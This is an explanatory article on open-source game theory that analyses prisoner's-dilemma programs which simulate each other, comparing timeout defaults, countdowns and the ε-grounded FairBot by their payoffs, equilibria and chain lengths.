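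In the equations, the 300 steps of calculation count as part of A's bookkeeping. They add to A's running time without increasing its budget for simulating B. When B allows only 200 steps, A's author can't fix the problem by lowering A's budget, even to zero, because the calculation alone exceeds B's limit.

### BudgetBot and the inspector

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* ran into the same fault while trying to avoid nested simulations. The plan was to check an opponent for a property called niceness. A nice program doesn't try to exploit an opponent that it believes will cooperate. If programs could recognise niceness from source code, they could cooperate with nice opponents and defect against all others without simulating them.

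The post's test is a program called NiceProbeInspector. It takes a copy of the opponent's code and replaces every call that would run the inspector to see its move with the answer "cooperate". It then checks whether the edited program can still defect. If it can't, the inspector cooperates.

BudgetBot is a budgeted FairBot that defects if its simulation takes more than one second. The inspector's edit replaces that simulation with an immediate answer of "cooperate", so the time limit can't expire. The inspector correctly concludes that BudgetBot is nice, and cooperates. But in the actual game, BudgetBot runs the unedited inspector, which has to copy, edit and analyse BudgetBot's code before it answers. If this takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects and gets 4, while the inspector gets 0.

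The inspector is thus a slow cooperator. It examines what BudgetBot does assuming an answer arrives, so it never observes the timeout. A budgeted FairBot with a longer limit, say ten seconds, would do better because it would normally see BudgetBot defect and would defect too, for 1 point each. The inspector could protect itself similarly by checking how long it has been running. If it has run for more than a second, and both programs run on similar machines, BudgetBot must have timed out, and the inspector should defect. That would only raise its payoff from 0 to 1, and it would have to finish sooner to get 3.

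BudgetBot does no better against another BudgetBot. The two have equal budgets and both default to defection, so they defect and get 1 each, although each would have cooperated with any program that cooperated quickly. Giving one of them a ten-second limit doesn't change the outcome. If one were replaced with a program that waits half a second and then cooperates, both programs would normally get 3.

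By default, Python stops a program once about 1,000 function calls are nested inside one another. Two BudgetBots that call each other directly would normally reach this limit long before a second has passed. The limit acts as an extra budget, but BudgetBot's code has a default move only for timeouts, so both programs would crash without returning a move.

The post's author stresses that BudgetBot can also time out against programs that simulate, so inspection isn't to blame. On this view, any program that has to reach a conclusion about its opponent with limited resources may fail to do so, whatever method it uses. The equations are consistent with this, but they also show that what a program loses by failing depends on its default. A program that defaults to defection loses cooperation it could have had, as two BudgetBots do, while one that defaults to cooperation loses its protection against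 defectors.

The reader who proposed "gas" under the post also suggested a different budget scheme, in which each player's program would start with one allotment and give part of it to any simulation it runs. That simulation could then give part of its share to simulations of its own. A simulated program would always have less gas than its simulator, so an author could keep enough in reserve to read the result and respond. However, the simulated opponent would also have less gas than the real one. If the opponent needs 600 steps to reach cooperation and gets 1,000 in the game but only 400 in the simulation, it cooperates in the game but runs out of gas in the simulation, and the simulator must again play a default.

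## What should a program do when its simulation runs out of time?

When a program's simulation of its opponent times out, the opponent could be another simulator waiting for an answer, a slow cooperator, or one written to waste time. The program has to play the same default against all three.

### Defecting by default

A budgeted FairBot that defaults to defection cooperates only if its simulation returns "cooperate" within the budget. It therefore gets at least 1 against any deterministic opponent that can't distinguish a simulation from the real game. An opponent that runs past the budget gets at most 1, whereas one that cooperates within the budget gets 3.

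However, two such programs always defect against each other, whatever their budgets. Each cooperates only with opponents that answer without waiting for it, so the default works best when few others use it. Suppose a share *x* of the programs in a large tournament are such FairBots and the rest are quick unconditional cooperators. A FairBot gets 3 against each cooperator and 1 against each other FairBot, for an average of 3 − 2*x*. The cooperators get 3 against everyone, so they do better than the FairBots.

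But the cooperators depend on the FairBots to make defection unprofitable for newcomers. An unconditional defector that joined this tournament would average 4(1 − *x*) + *x* = 4 − 3*x*, which is more than 3 if *x* is below a third. The FairBots provide this protection but earn less than the cooperators.

### Cooperating by default

Two budgeted FairBots that both default to cooperation get 3 each, again regardless of their budgets. But an opponent can exploit them by reading the budget in their source code and stalling until it runs out.

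```
staller(opponent):
    n = the time budget in the opponent's source code
    count to n + 1
    return defect
```

The FairBot uses its whole budget simulating the staller's count, times out and cooperates. The staller then defects and gets 4, and the FairBot gets 0. If simulating a program is slower than running it, the staller can stop counting sooner. Against a budget of 200 steps and a slowdown factor of 3, it can defect at step 67.

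A longer budget only makes the staller count for longer. Hiding the budget doesn't help much either. Even if a program draws its budget at random when it starts, a staller can count past the largest value the code allows.

The FairBot could look at the opponent's text before it falls back on its default. Filan, who once entered a tournament of this kind, thought that simple checks of the text were better than nothing for programs that can't do much computation on their opponents. For example, a FairBot might cooperate after a timeout only if the opponent's code contains an instruction to run its own opponent, which would suggest an honest simulator. But whoever writes a staller can add that instruction where it will never run.

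Discounting payoffs for time doesn't solve the problem. With the discount that Fortnow suggests, a staller would have to count to about 288 billion before its payoff of 4 shrank to 3. The discount also applies to honest programs. If the shorter of two honest budgets is *n* steps, both programs need at least *n* steps to answer, so neither gets more than 3δ^*n*. The player with the longer budget could switch to a program that stalls just past *n* and get about 4δ^*n*, which is about a third more however large *n* is. At 288 billion steps, the honest programs would get only about 2.25 each, and either player would do better still by cooperating immediately.

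### When the organiser sets the deadline

A generous budget might seem to protect a FairBot if the organiser stops every program at the same point, because a staller then can't count forever. Suppose every program has *L* steps, and the FairBot uses as many of them as it can. After *c* steps of bookkeeping, and with a slowdown factor of *s*, it can follow its opponent for at most

(*L* − *c*) / *s* steps,

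while the opponent has *L*. With *L* = 1,000, *c* = 10 and *s* = 3, the FairBot sees the first 330 steps. An opponent that defects anywhere from step 331 to step 1,000 meets the organiser's deadline and stays out of the simulation's reach.

Raising the deadline to a million steps doesn't close this gap. The FairBot can still simulate only about the first third of its opponent's run. Even without any slowdown, it would miss the last 10 steps, because it has to do everything its opponent does plus some work of its own.

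#### Late is different from never

Without a deadline, a deterministic opponent can't exploit a default of cooperation. Suppose a naive FairBot simulates its opponent with no time budget and copies its move, and a program that runs forever counts as having cooperated. An opponent that halts gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, because the naive FairBot makes the same move. If the opponent never halts, neither does the naive FairBot, so both count as cooperating and each gets 3.

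Two naive FairBots run forever and get 3 each. No opponent gets more than 3 against a naive FairBot, so the pair is a program equilibrium. A staller gets only 1 because it has to stop counting to defect, and the naive FairBot waits for it to stop.

This works only for a program that does nothing except copy. Program V, described earlier, first tests how its opponent treats the unconditional defector. If an opponent loops forever in that test but defects in the real game, V never returns a move, so V counts as cooperating and the opponent gets 4.

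In practice, the organiser also needs a time limit. If every program still running after *L* steps counts as a cooperator, an opponent can again exploit the naive FairBot by defecting exactly at step *L*. The opponent gets 4, because FairBot needs more than *L* steps to detect the defection.

#### A secret deadline

The organiser can make stalling riskier by keeping the deadline secret. Suppose the deadline starts at 1,000 steps. The organiser tosses a coin until it lands tails, and multiplies the deadline by ten for every head. The programs don't know the result, and any program still running at the deadline counts as cooperating.

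A staller now has to guess. Say it defects at step 10,000 against a naive FairBot with *s* = 3 and *c* = 10.

- If the deadline is 1,000, both programs count as cooperating and get 3.
- If the deadline is exactly 10,000, the staller gets 4.
- If the deadline is longer, it is at least 100,000. The naive FairBot needs only 30,010 steps to copy the defection, and each player gets 1.

The last two cases are equally likely, so the staller averages 2.5 across them. It would have got 3 by cooperating.

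The organiser must limit the number of tosses, and a staller that aims at the longest possible deadline still gains about 0.001 points on average when the limit is ten. But with that limit, the longest deadline is 10¹³ steps, or nearly three hours at a billion steps per second, and two naive FairBots always use all the time they have.

### Cooperating with some probability

A program could also mix the two defaults. For example, after a timeout, a budgeted FairBot could cooperate with probability *q* and defect with probability 1 − *q*.

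In the money version of the game, a player's average payoff is the probability that they defect, plus three times the probability that their opponent cooperates. This gives three results:

- A staller always defects, and its opponent cooperates with probability *q*. The staller averages 1 + 3*q*.
- A quick cooperator never defects, and the FairBot copies its cooperation. It gets 3.
- If two of these FairBots play each other and both time out, each defects with probability 1 − *q* and meets cooperation with probability *q*. Each averages (1 − *q*) + 3*q* = 1 + 2*q*.

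A quick cooperator does at least as well as a staller if 1 + 3*q* ≤ 3, or *q* ≤ 2/3. Oesterheld gives the same upper limit for the probability that an ε-grounded FairBot cooperates without simulating.

| Probability of cooperating after a timeout | Staller gets | FairBot gets against the staller | Quick cooperator gets | Two such FairBots get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 each |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 1.67 each |
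| 2/3 | 3 | 0.33 | 3 | 2.33 each |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 each |

At *q* = 2/3, stalling no longer beats quick cooperation, but two of these FairBots get only 2.33 each. Either player could switch to a quick cooperator and get 3, so the pair is not an equilibrium. The same is true for every other *q* below 1, because each player then gets 1 + 2*q*, which is less than 3. At *q* = 1, both players get 3, but either could stall and get 4.

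Unequal budgets don't change the average payoff. The program with the longer budget simulates its opponent's random default and copies the result, so it also cooperates with probability *q*, and both players still average 1 + 2*q*. If the programs shared their random numbers, their moves would always match. They would each get 3 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise, which also averages 1 + 2*q*.

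The mixed default mainly helps slow but honest opponents. An unconditional cooperator that exceeds the time budget gets an average of 3*q* points (2 at *q* = 2/3) instead of 0.

### Counting down

A countdown ends the chain of simulations at a fixed depth instead of after a fixed time. A reader proposed one such scheme, called "gas", in a comment on *A failed solution to open-source game theory*. In its simplest version, each program receives a counter *g*, subtracts one, and passes the result to the program it simulates. A program that receives zero plays a fixed move without simulating anything.

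```
countdown_fairbot(opponent, g):
    if g = 0: return the fixed move
    result = run opponent on the source code of countdown_fairbot, with g - 1
    return result
```

This is a form of grounding. It needs no time budget as long as the opponent halts, so an opponent gains nothing by stalling. The countdown FairBot waits for the staller to finish counting, then copies its defection.

Suppose A and B are both countdown FairBots, and the organiser starts both real runs at the same *g*. A(*g*) runs B(*g* − 1), which runs A(*g* − 2), and so on. Starting from 2 and from 3, the chains look like this:

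```
Start at 2:   A(2) runs B(1), which runs A(0)
              B(2) runs A(1), which runs B(0)

Start at 3:   A(3) runs B(2), which runs A(1), which runs B(0)
              B(3) runs A(2), which runs B(1), which runs A(0)
```

Each program's chain ends with its own fixed move if the count starts at an even number, and with its opponent's if the count starts at an odd number. When both programs have the same fixed move, this makes no difference, and both get 3 if the move is to cooperate or 1 if it is to defect. It does make a difference when the fixed moves differ, such as when A cooperates at zero and B defects.

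| Starting count | A's move | B's move | Payoffs for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperate | defect | 0, 4 |
| 1 | defect | cooperate | 4, 0 |
| 2 | cooperate | defect | 0, 4 |
| 3 | defect | cooperate | 4, 0 |

One player always gets 4 and the other always gets 0, and adding one to the starting count swaps their payoffs. Both programs work as their authors intended, and neither was designed to exploit the other. A's author, who chose the friendlier move for when the count reaches zero, gets either the best or the worst payoff in the game depending on whether the organiser picked an odd starting count.

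The organiser can prevent this by starting the two counts one apart. If A starts at 2 and B at 3, both chains end at A(0), so both programs cooperate and get 3 each. If A starts at 3 and B at 2, both chains end at B(0), so both programs defect and get 1 each. In either case, one program's fixed move decides the game. The same happened with unequal time budgets, where the default of the program with much less time decided the game.

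### The counter shows which run is real

A more serious fault of the countdown is that a program can use it to detect whether it is being simulated, even if both programs are written to cooperate at zero. If everyone knows that the organiser starts every real run at 10, a counter of 9 or less means that the run is a simulation and the program's move won't count.

```
two_faced(opponent, g):
    if g = 10: return defect
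    otherwise: return cooperate
```

A countdown FairBot that starts at 10 simulates the two-faced program with a counter of 9. The simulation outputs "cooperate", so the FairBot cooperates. In the real game, the two-faced program receives 10 and defects, so it gets 4 and the FairBot gets 0.

A more sophisticated simulator would have the same problem, because it would still run its opponent only with counters below 10. A player can therefore change what their program does at 10 alone without changing the result of any simulation. Since the opponent's move stays the same, defecting at 10 always earns one point more than cooperating. This is the dominance argument from the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which open source code was supposed to avoid. If both programs base their moves only on simulations with lower counters, mutual defection is the only possible outcome of a program equilibrium.

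Cooperation breaks down in a similar way when two people play the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last one, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. In the countdown, the real run corresponds to the last round, and because it is the only run with a payoff, the argument takes only one step.

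#### Hiding the counter

A simulator could pass its opponent a false count. Suppose A's real run passes on 10 instead of 9. The two-faced program then defects in the simulation too, A copies it, and each gets 1. Against an honest countdown FairBot, the chain still ends, because every later run subtracts one as usual. But only one of the two players can use this trick, because if B's real run also passes on 10, A(10) runs B(10), which runs A(10) again, and the regress returns.

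If the allotment is a number of computation steps, a program can check how many it has left. A full allotment means the run is real rather than simulated. A simulator could show the simulated program a full allotment and still stop it early, but it would then need a timeout default after all.

An organiser can also give programs a counter by accident. If both real runs start at noon and programs can read the clock, a run that starts a fraction of a second later must be a simulation. A program can likewise detect that it is being simulated if its language lets it check how many function calls it is nested inside. To prevent this, the organiser must block access to such information, or the simulator must replace it with false readings.

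#### Hiding where the count began

The counter reveals which run is real only because everyone knows its starting value. When Cooper and colleagues build programs that stop at random, a simulated program can't determine how many simulations are above it, and so can't determine that it is a simulation. They compare this to a repeated game that has a small probability of ending after each round, so nobody knows whether the current round is the last.

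A player can get a similar effect by choosing a program at random before submitting it. Oesterheld described one way to Filan, using a list of programs:

- Rank 0 is the unconditional cooperator.
- Rank 1 cooperates if its opponent cooperates with rank 0.
- Rank 2 cooperates if its opponent cooperates with rank 1, and so on up the list.

The player draws a rank at random and submits the program of that rank. The opponent can read the rank, just as it could read a counter. But if the opponent faces rank 0, the game may be real or may be a simulation run by rank 1. Oesterheld gives this possibility as a reason to cooperate even with a program that seems to cooperate with everyone.

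An opponent that defects against rank 0 gains 1 point if the player submitted rank 0 and loses 3 points if the player submitted rank 1, so cooperating is at least as good if rank 1 is at least a third as likely as rank 0. The same condition holds for every other rank and the one above it. If each rank is exactly a third as likely as the one below, rank 0 has a probability of 2/3, which is also the limit for the mixed default.

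Such a list has to be endless, because no program tests how the opponent plays against the highest rank. With 100 equally likely ranks, an opponent can cooperate with the first 99 and defect against the last, for an average of 3.01. That is only 0.01 more than mutual cooperation gives, whereas a two-faced program gains a full point from a countdown. If both players draw from such lists, each test lowers one of the ranks until a program reaches rank 0 and cooperates, so both get 3. A program can also randomize each time it runs, cooperating outright with a small probability and otherwise simulating its opponent.

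### What each default requires of the opponent

If a program keeps a time budget, the right default depends on why opponents exceed that budget. Some opponents have longer budgets, so their simulations will reach the default and copy it. These opponents are a fraction *f* of the slow ones. The rest make a move that doesn't depend on the default. They include stallers, slow unconditional cooperators, and simulators that also time out.

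Against an opponent that copies the default, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 1, a difference of 2. Against all the others, defecting earns 1 point more, whatever they do. If *f* is the fraction of slow opponents that are copiers, cooperating by default is therefore better on average when 2*f* > 1 − *f*, that is, when *f* is more than a third. If four out of ten copy and six stall, cooperating earns 12 points in total and defecting earns 10. With three copiers and seven stallers, cooperating earns 9 and defecting earns 10.

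Against a fixed set of opponents, a mixed default always scores between the two pure defaults, so it never beats the better one. It can help only if the opponents' authors read the program before writing their own and would otherwise choose to stall.

That possibility also makes the share of copiers hard to rely on. Once an author publishes a program that cooperates after a timeout, everyone who reads it has a reason to submit a staller. Cooperating by default is safest when the other authors have already submitted their programs or would rather not exploit it. Defecting by default doesn't depend on their goodwill, but it works only if the opponent answers within the budget without waiting for the FairBot's move. A countdown that ends in cooperation works only if the opponent makes the same move at every count or cannot determine where the count started. These conditions apply to programs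 that simulate. Two programs that instead search for proofs of each other's cooperation can both defect by default and still cooperate.

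## How does cooperating with a small probability, without simulating, end the regress?

A countdown ends the chain of simulations, but an opponent can read the counter and tell a simulation from the real game. The ε-grounded FairBot replaces the counter with a random draw. Each time it runs, it cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. In pseudocode, following Oesterheld:

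```
grounded_fairbot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return cooperate
    result = run opponent on the source code of grounded_fairbot
    return result
```

Without the line that contains ε, this is the naive FairBot.

### One run from start to finish

Let A and B both be ε-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.1. Each run draws a random number between 0 and 1, and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.1. A real run of A might go like this:

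```
A(B)               real run: draws 0.62, so it runs B
  B(A)             simulation 1: draws 0.35, so it runs A
    A(B)           simulation 2: draws 0.91, so it runs B
      B(A)         simulation 3: draws 0.04 and returns "cooperate"
    A(B)           simulation 2 copies "cooperate"
  B(A)             simulation 1 copies "cooperate"
A(B)               the real run copies "cooperate" and plays it
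```

The low number comes up at the fourth level, counting the real run as the first. That run returns a move without starting another simulation, and the three waiting runs above it pass the move up. A chain ends at exactly this level about 7 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1).

B's real move comes from a separate run with its own random numbers. That run might draw 0.07 first and cooperate without simulating anything. The two chains usually differ in length, but both end in "cooperate".

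Each level of simulation needs a new random number. Suppose a program runs every simulation in a fresh copy of the interpreter, and each copy starts its random number generator from the same seed. If the real run draws 0.62 and goes on to simulate, every simulation below it also draws 0.62 and simulates, so the regress never ends.

### Why the chain ends, and ends in cooperation

A chain gets past *n* levels only if *n* consecutive draws are ε or higher, which has probability (1 − ε)^*n*. This probability approaches 0 as *n* grows. With ε = 0.1, about one chain in 38,000 gets past 100 levels. An endless chain is conceivable, but its probability is smaller than any positive number and therefore zero, so the programs halt with probability 1.

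The authors don't have to choose the same ε. Any two neighbouring levels contain one run of A and one run of B, so a chain gets past 2*n* levels with probability

((1 − ε_A)(1 − ε_B))^*n*.

This approaches 0 as long as ε_A or ε_B is above zero. Even if B is a naive FairBot, with ε_B = 0, A still runs at every second level, so A's author can end the regress without any change to B.

Each program can defect only by copying a defection, and in a chain of these two programs there is none to copy. The last run returns "cooperate", and every run above it copies that result. Both players always get 3, whatever the value of ε.

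The mixed timeout default gave two honest programs less than 3 points each because it chose randomly between cooperating and defecting. The ε-grounded FairBot chooses randomly between cooperating and simulating, so an unlucky draw adds running time but loses no points.

### When cooperating is the best reply

This pair is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Suppose player 2 submits any program that halts against A, and let *x* be the probability that it cooperates with A. A's simulation of that program also returns "cooperate" with probability *x*. A therefore cooperates without simulating with probability ε, and simulates the program and copies its cooperation with probability (1 − ε)*x*.

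In the money version of the game, player 2 receives $1 by defecting and $3 whenever A cooperates. The average payoff is

(1 − *x*) + 3(ε + (1 − ε)*x*) = 1 + 3ε + *x*(2 − 3ε).

If 2 − 3ε is positive, the payoff rises with *x*, and player 2 does best by cooperating every time, which earns 3. At ε = 2/3 every *x* earns 3, and above 2/3 defecting earns more. Oesterheld's condition for a pair of these programs is therefore that each ε is at most 2/3 and at least one is above zero. Each player's ε limits what the other could gain by defecting. If A used ε = 0.8, the two programs would still cooperate with each other, but player 2 could switch to the unconditional defector and average 3.4.

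Cooperating always costs player 2 $1, but it brings in $3 only if A looks, which happens with probability 1 − ε. So cooperating is worthwhile if 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, which means ε can be at most 2/3. If cooperation gave the other player $2 instead of $3, the limit would be 1/2.

An opponent that departs slightly from cooperation loses only a little against the ε-grounded FairBot. With ε = 0.01, an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time gets an average payoff of about 2.90. The exact-copy program would have defected against it, leaving it with at most 1. In the February 2026 interview with Filan, Oesterheld said it was unclear how harshly a program should treat an opponent that defects 5 per cent of the time. The ε-grounded FairBot's response is nearly proportional because it copies its opponent.

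#### What defectors gain

At *x* = 0 the formula gives 1 + 3ε. An unconditional defector therefore earns 3ε more than it would against a program that always defected against it, and the FairBot loses ε by cooperating with it with probability ε.

| ε | Unconditional defector gets | FairBot gets against it | Two ε-grounded FairBots get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 3 each |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 3 each |
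| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 each |
| 2/3 | 3 | 0.33 | 3 each |

When ε is small, an ε-grounded FairBot loses little by occasionally cooperating with a defector. In a tournament that contains only unconditional defectors and ε-grounded FairBots, with ε = 0.01, a newcomer does better entering as a FairBot than as a defector if FairBots make up more than about 0.5 per cent of the field. At ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 5.6 per cent. The drawback of making ε even smaller is that the chains of simulations get longer.

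If the rules count failing to halt as defection, an opponent that never halts gains no more than a defector does. The FairBot cooperates without simulating with probability ε and otherwise never halts either, so the opponent again averages 1 + 3ε.

### Why the opponent can't tell which run is real

The two-faced program beat the countdown by cooperating in simulations and defecting in the real game. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, it can't distinguish the two, because in both it receives the FairBot's source code and a fresh random string. The FairBot's code is also the same at every level, as is its probability of stopping.

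With ε = 0.1, ten games against a FairBot involve an average of nineteen runs of an opponent that doesn't itself simulate, ten real and nine simulated. If the opponent's author makes it defect in the real runs, it gains one point per game, or ten in total. But the same instruction makes it defect in the nine simulations, and the FairBot copies each of those defections. The opponent loses three points each time, or 27 in total, for a net loss of 17.

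As with the countdown, this protection fails if programs can read a clock or check how deeply they are nested.

### If one author's program defects outright

Copying returns a defection just as it returns a cooperation, so if both authors write "return defect" in the line that contains ε, every chain ends in a defection and each player gets 1. A cautious author might still be tempted by this version, because an unconditional defector earns exactly 1 against it. But a pair of such programs is not an equilibrium, since either player could switch to the unconditional cooperator and average 3 − 3ε.

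Now suppose A cooperates outright with probability ε and B defects outright with the same probability. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that A and B cooperate in the real game. Then

*a* = ε + (1 − ε)*b*

*b* = (1 − ε)*a*

and the solution is *a* = 1/(2 − ε), *b* = (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). At ε = 0.01, A cooperates 50.3 per cent of the time and B 49.7 per cent. Each chain alternates between the two programs, and the first to draw a low number decides how the chain ends. In a chain that starts with A, A draws first and has a slight advantage, and the same goes for B in the other chain.

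The two chains use separate random numbers, so the moves are independent, and each of the four combinations occurs about a quarter of the time. A averages 1.99 and B averages 2.01. In about half of all games, one player gets 4 and the other gets 0. The countdown with different fixed moves always ended that way, and the starting count determined who got the 4.

A's author can make more chains end in A's cooperation by raising ε. If ε is 0.03 and B's chance of outright defection is 0.01, both programs cooperate about three-quarters of the time and both players average about 2.5. B's author would do better to remove the outright defection. B would then be a naive FairBot, every chain would end in A's cooperation, and each player would get 3.

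### Where the idea came from

In the 2013 LessWrong discussion before Mennen's tournament, a commenter posted pseudocode for a "mimic bot". With probability ε, the bot cooperated without simulating, which ended the recursion. Otherwise, it ran the opponent on the mimic bot's own source code. The commenter noted that cooperating was the best reply to this bot as long as ε was below one half. That limit assumes cooperation is worth 2 to the other player.

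A later relative, NicerBot, uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the oracle themselves. In one version, NicerBot cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it obtains the opponent's probability of cooperating from the oracle and cooperates with that probability. No program runs another, so there is no chain to end, but the oracle's answers must fit both programs. For two NicerBots, that means

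*a* = ε + (1 − ε)*b* and *b* = ε + (1 − ε)*a*,

and the only solution is *a* = *b* = 1. If ε were zero, both equations would reduce to *a* = *b*, and any shared probability would fit, from certain defection to certain cooperation. This is why Filan remarked that two programs that simply copy each other could work with a reflective oracle, depending on which oracle they had. Even a tiny ε removes every solution except mutual cooperation.

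*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a post on replacing proofs with predictions, objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. This is true of the version the post describes, which differs in that it adds ε to the opponent's probability of cooperating. At ε = 0.01, that version always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, so the opponent averages 3.01. The same opponent averages only 2.98 against the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates less when its opponent does.

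The post proposes a program without this drawback. Each player receives a prediction of the other's move, which includes the other's own prediction, and so on. The program copies the predicted move, or cooperates if the prediction is empty, which has probability zero in actual play. It never cooperates more often than its opponent does. But a commenter pointed out that real agents would have to produce these predictions themselves and guard against opponents that behave well whenever the string of predictions is finite and defect when it is infinite.

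In a 2018 journal article, Oesterheld presented the version that simulates its opponent and extended the idea to other two-player games by turning strategies for repeated games into programs for one-shot games.

### Tit for tat inside a single game

Tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld argues that the ε-grounded FairBot does much the same. The run that cooperates outright corresponds to the first round, since it has no earlier move to copy. Each run above it corresponds to a later round, and the real run corresponds to the last.

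The payoffs also match those of a repeated game in which every round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, so that it lasts ten rounds on average. Against tit for tat, an unconditional defector gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. This adds up to 13, or 1.3 per round, which is also its average against the FairBot with ε = 0.1. Tit for tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 0.9 per round, the same as the FairBot's average.

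Every round of the repeated game adds to the payoff, while in the program game only the real run counts, which corresponds to the last round. Each round that is reached has probability ε of being the last, so the expected payoff from the last round is ε times the expected total. Cooper and colleagues prove the same relation for a wider class of programs that share their random numbers.

The program also inherits a weakness. When two players both use tit for tat, one accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations. Suppose that every run of either FairBot outputs the wrong move 1 per cent of the time. The probability *a* that a run cooperates then satisfies

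*a* = 0.01 + 0.98(ε + (1 − ε)*a*).

At ε = 0.01 the two programs cooperate only about 66 per cent of the time, with an average payoff of 2.33 each. At ε = 0.1 they cooperate 92 per cent of the time and average 2.83. A smaller ε makes the chain of simulations longer, so an error is more likely somewhere in it, and the levels above an error copy it. A larger ε therefore reduces the harm from errors when two honest programs meet, though it also gives more to defectors.

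### Other ways to respond

An author can change two things in the program: the move that it makes outright and the way it responds to a simulated move. The general form, which Oesterheld calls the εGroundedπBot, leaves both open:

```
grounded_bot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return the opening move
    result = run opponent on the source code of grounded_bot
    return the chosen response to result
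```

Oesterheld proves that such a program inherits properties of the repeated-game strategy behind it. He told Filan that one of these is exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. A defector beats tit for tat by 4 points, all from the first round. It beats the FairBot by (1 + 3ε) − (1 − ε) = 4ε, which is those 4 points multiplied by ε.

In the interview, Oesterheld wondered how much variety this form allows, given that the program sees only a single move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the answer is very little. Take a forgiving FairBot, which responds to a simulated defection by cooperating anyway with probability *g*. It defects only if it simulates, finds a defection and doesn't forgive it, so its probability of defecting is

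(1 − ε)(1 − *g*)(1 − *x*).

An ordinary ε-grounded FairBot with a larger ε has the same probability of cooperating. With ε = 0.01 and *g* = 0.1, the forgiving program plays exactly like an ordinary one with ε = 0.109, but it needs much longer chains of simulations.

A program that sees only one move also can't use some familiar strategies. Filan gave the example of win-stay, lose-switch, which repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. A program would have to simulate itself as well as its opponent to find its own last move. Grim trigger, which always defects once the opponent has defected, needs the whole history. Either strategy would take several simulations per run, so the chain of simulations would branch.

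Cooper and colleagues give an example in which one observation isn't enough even with two players. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then either is greedy and returns $2, or is generous and returns $4. The players might want an agreement in which player 1 always sends the money and player 2 is generous about half the time. But if player 1 runs a single simulation and sees player 2 being greedy, it can't tell whether player 2 is following the agreement or is always greedy. If it kept the money as punishment, it would often be punishing an honest partner. Cooper and colleagues show that Oesterheld's program can't sustain any such mixture, but a program that looks at more than one earlier step can.

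### Should it cooperate with programs that always cooperate?

Filan told Oesterheld he found it sad that the FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Each player gets 3, though the player using the FairBot could have got 4 by defecting. Filan wanted a program that could check whether its opponent would cooperate even if the program itself defected, and then take advantage of opponents that would.

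Oesterheld replied that how bad this is depends on who wrote the opponent. If most opponents are objects that nobody designed for strategy, like a rock with "cooperate" written on it, there is little reason to cooperate with them. But an author who knows the subject might have drawn the unconditional cooperator from the list of ranked programs described earlier, and then defecting against it is risky. He added that people consider tit for tat reasonable even though it also cooperates with unconditional cooperators.

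Filan answered that people do submit badly thought-out programs to real tournaments, and that one would want to exploit them. Oesterheld agreed, and said that an author in a tournament should mostly try to do so. He guessed that perhaps 30 per cent of entries do nothing useful, and thought that very few would use a scheme as elaborate as the list.

He also thought the feature was hard to remove. In a repeated game, a player can defect once, say in round 20, and see whether the opponent retaliates. In a one-shot game, the program would have to work out what its opponent would do if the program defected, even though its own code may already determine that it cooperates. Filan could say what this meant for programs that search for proofs, but was unsure how to define it for programs that simulate. An author can add a rule to defect against any opponent that never looks at its input. Oesterheld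 called such rules hacky, and they catch only the simplest cases, since a program can read its opponent's code and then ignore it.

Such a rule earns 1 extra point against each unconditional cooperator it recognises, 4 instead of 3. But it loses about 2 points against each program that tests how its opponents treat unconditional cooperators, because that program now defects and the FairBot copies it. The rule therefore raises the FairBot's total score if recognisable cooperators outnumber programs that run this test by more than about two to one. That is likely in a tournament of the kind Oesterheld described, and much less likely against an author who has read his papers.

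## How long does the random stopping rule take, and how often does it miss a deadline?

Two ε-grounded FairBots always end up cooperating, but nothing in their code limits how long that takes. Counting the real run as the first level, each level ends the chain with probability ε. The chain therefore has exactly *k* levels with probability

(1 − ε)^(*k* − 1) × ε,

because the first *k* − 1 draws must all lead to another simulation and the next one must not. This is a geometric distribution, as Cooper and colleagues note. The number of die rolls up to the first six follows the same distribution, with ε = 1/6.

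For the average, *A failed solution to open-source game theory* supplies the useful fact that each call to the program leads to 1 − ε further calls on average. The expected number of levels is then

1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

At ε = 0.01, that makes 100 levels, counting the real run and 99 simulations. Long chains arise only when the opponent simulates too. Against an unconditional cooperator or defector, the FairBot runs at most one simulation, however small ε is.

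Chain lengths vary widely around the average. At ε = 0.01, half of the chains end within 69 levels, but one in a hundred goes past 458. The draws are independent, so a long wait doesn't mean that a chain is nearly finished. A chain that has already reached level 500 still has 100 levels to go on average.

Suppose a deadline leaves room for *K* levels. The chain misses it with probability (1 − ε)^*K*, the chance of getting past *K* levels.

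| ε | Average number of levels | Chains that need more than 100 levels | Levels needed to fail only 0.1% of the time | Unconditional defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 36.6% | 688 | 1.03 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 13.3% | 342 | 1.06 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.6% | 135 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.003% | 66 | 1.30 |

If the deadline allows just enough time for the average chain, the program will miss it more than a third of the time. For a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the deadline must allow nearly seven times the average.

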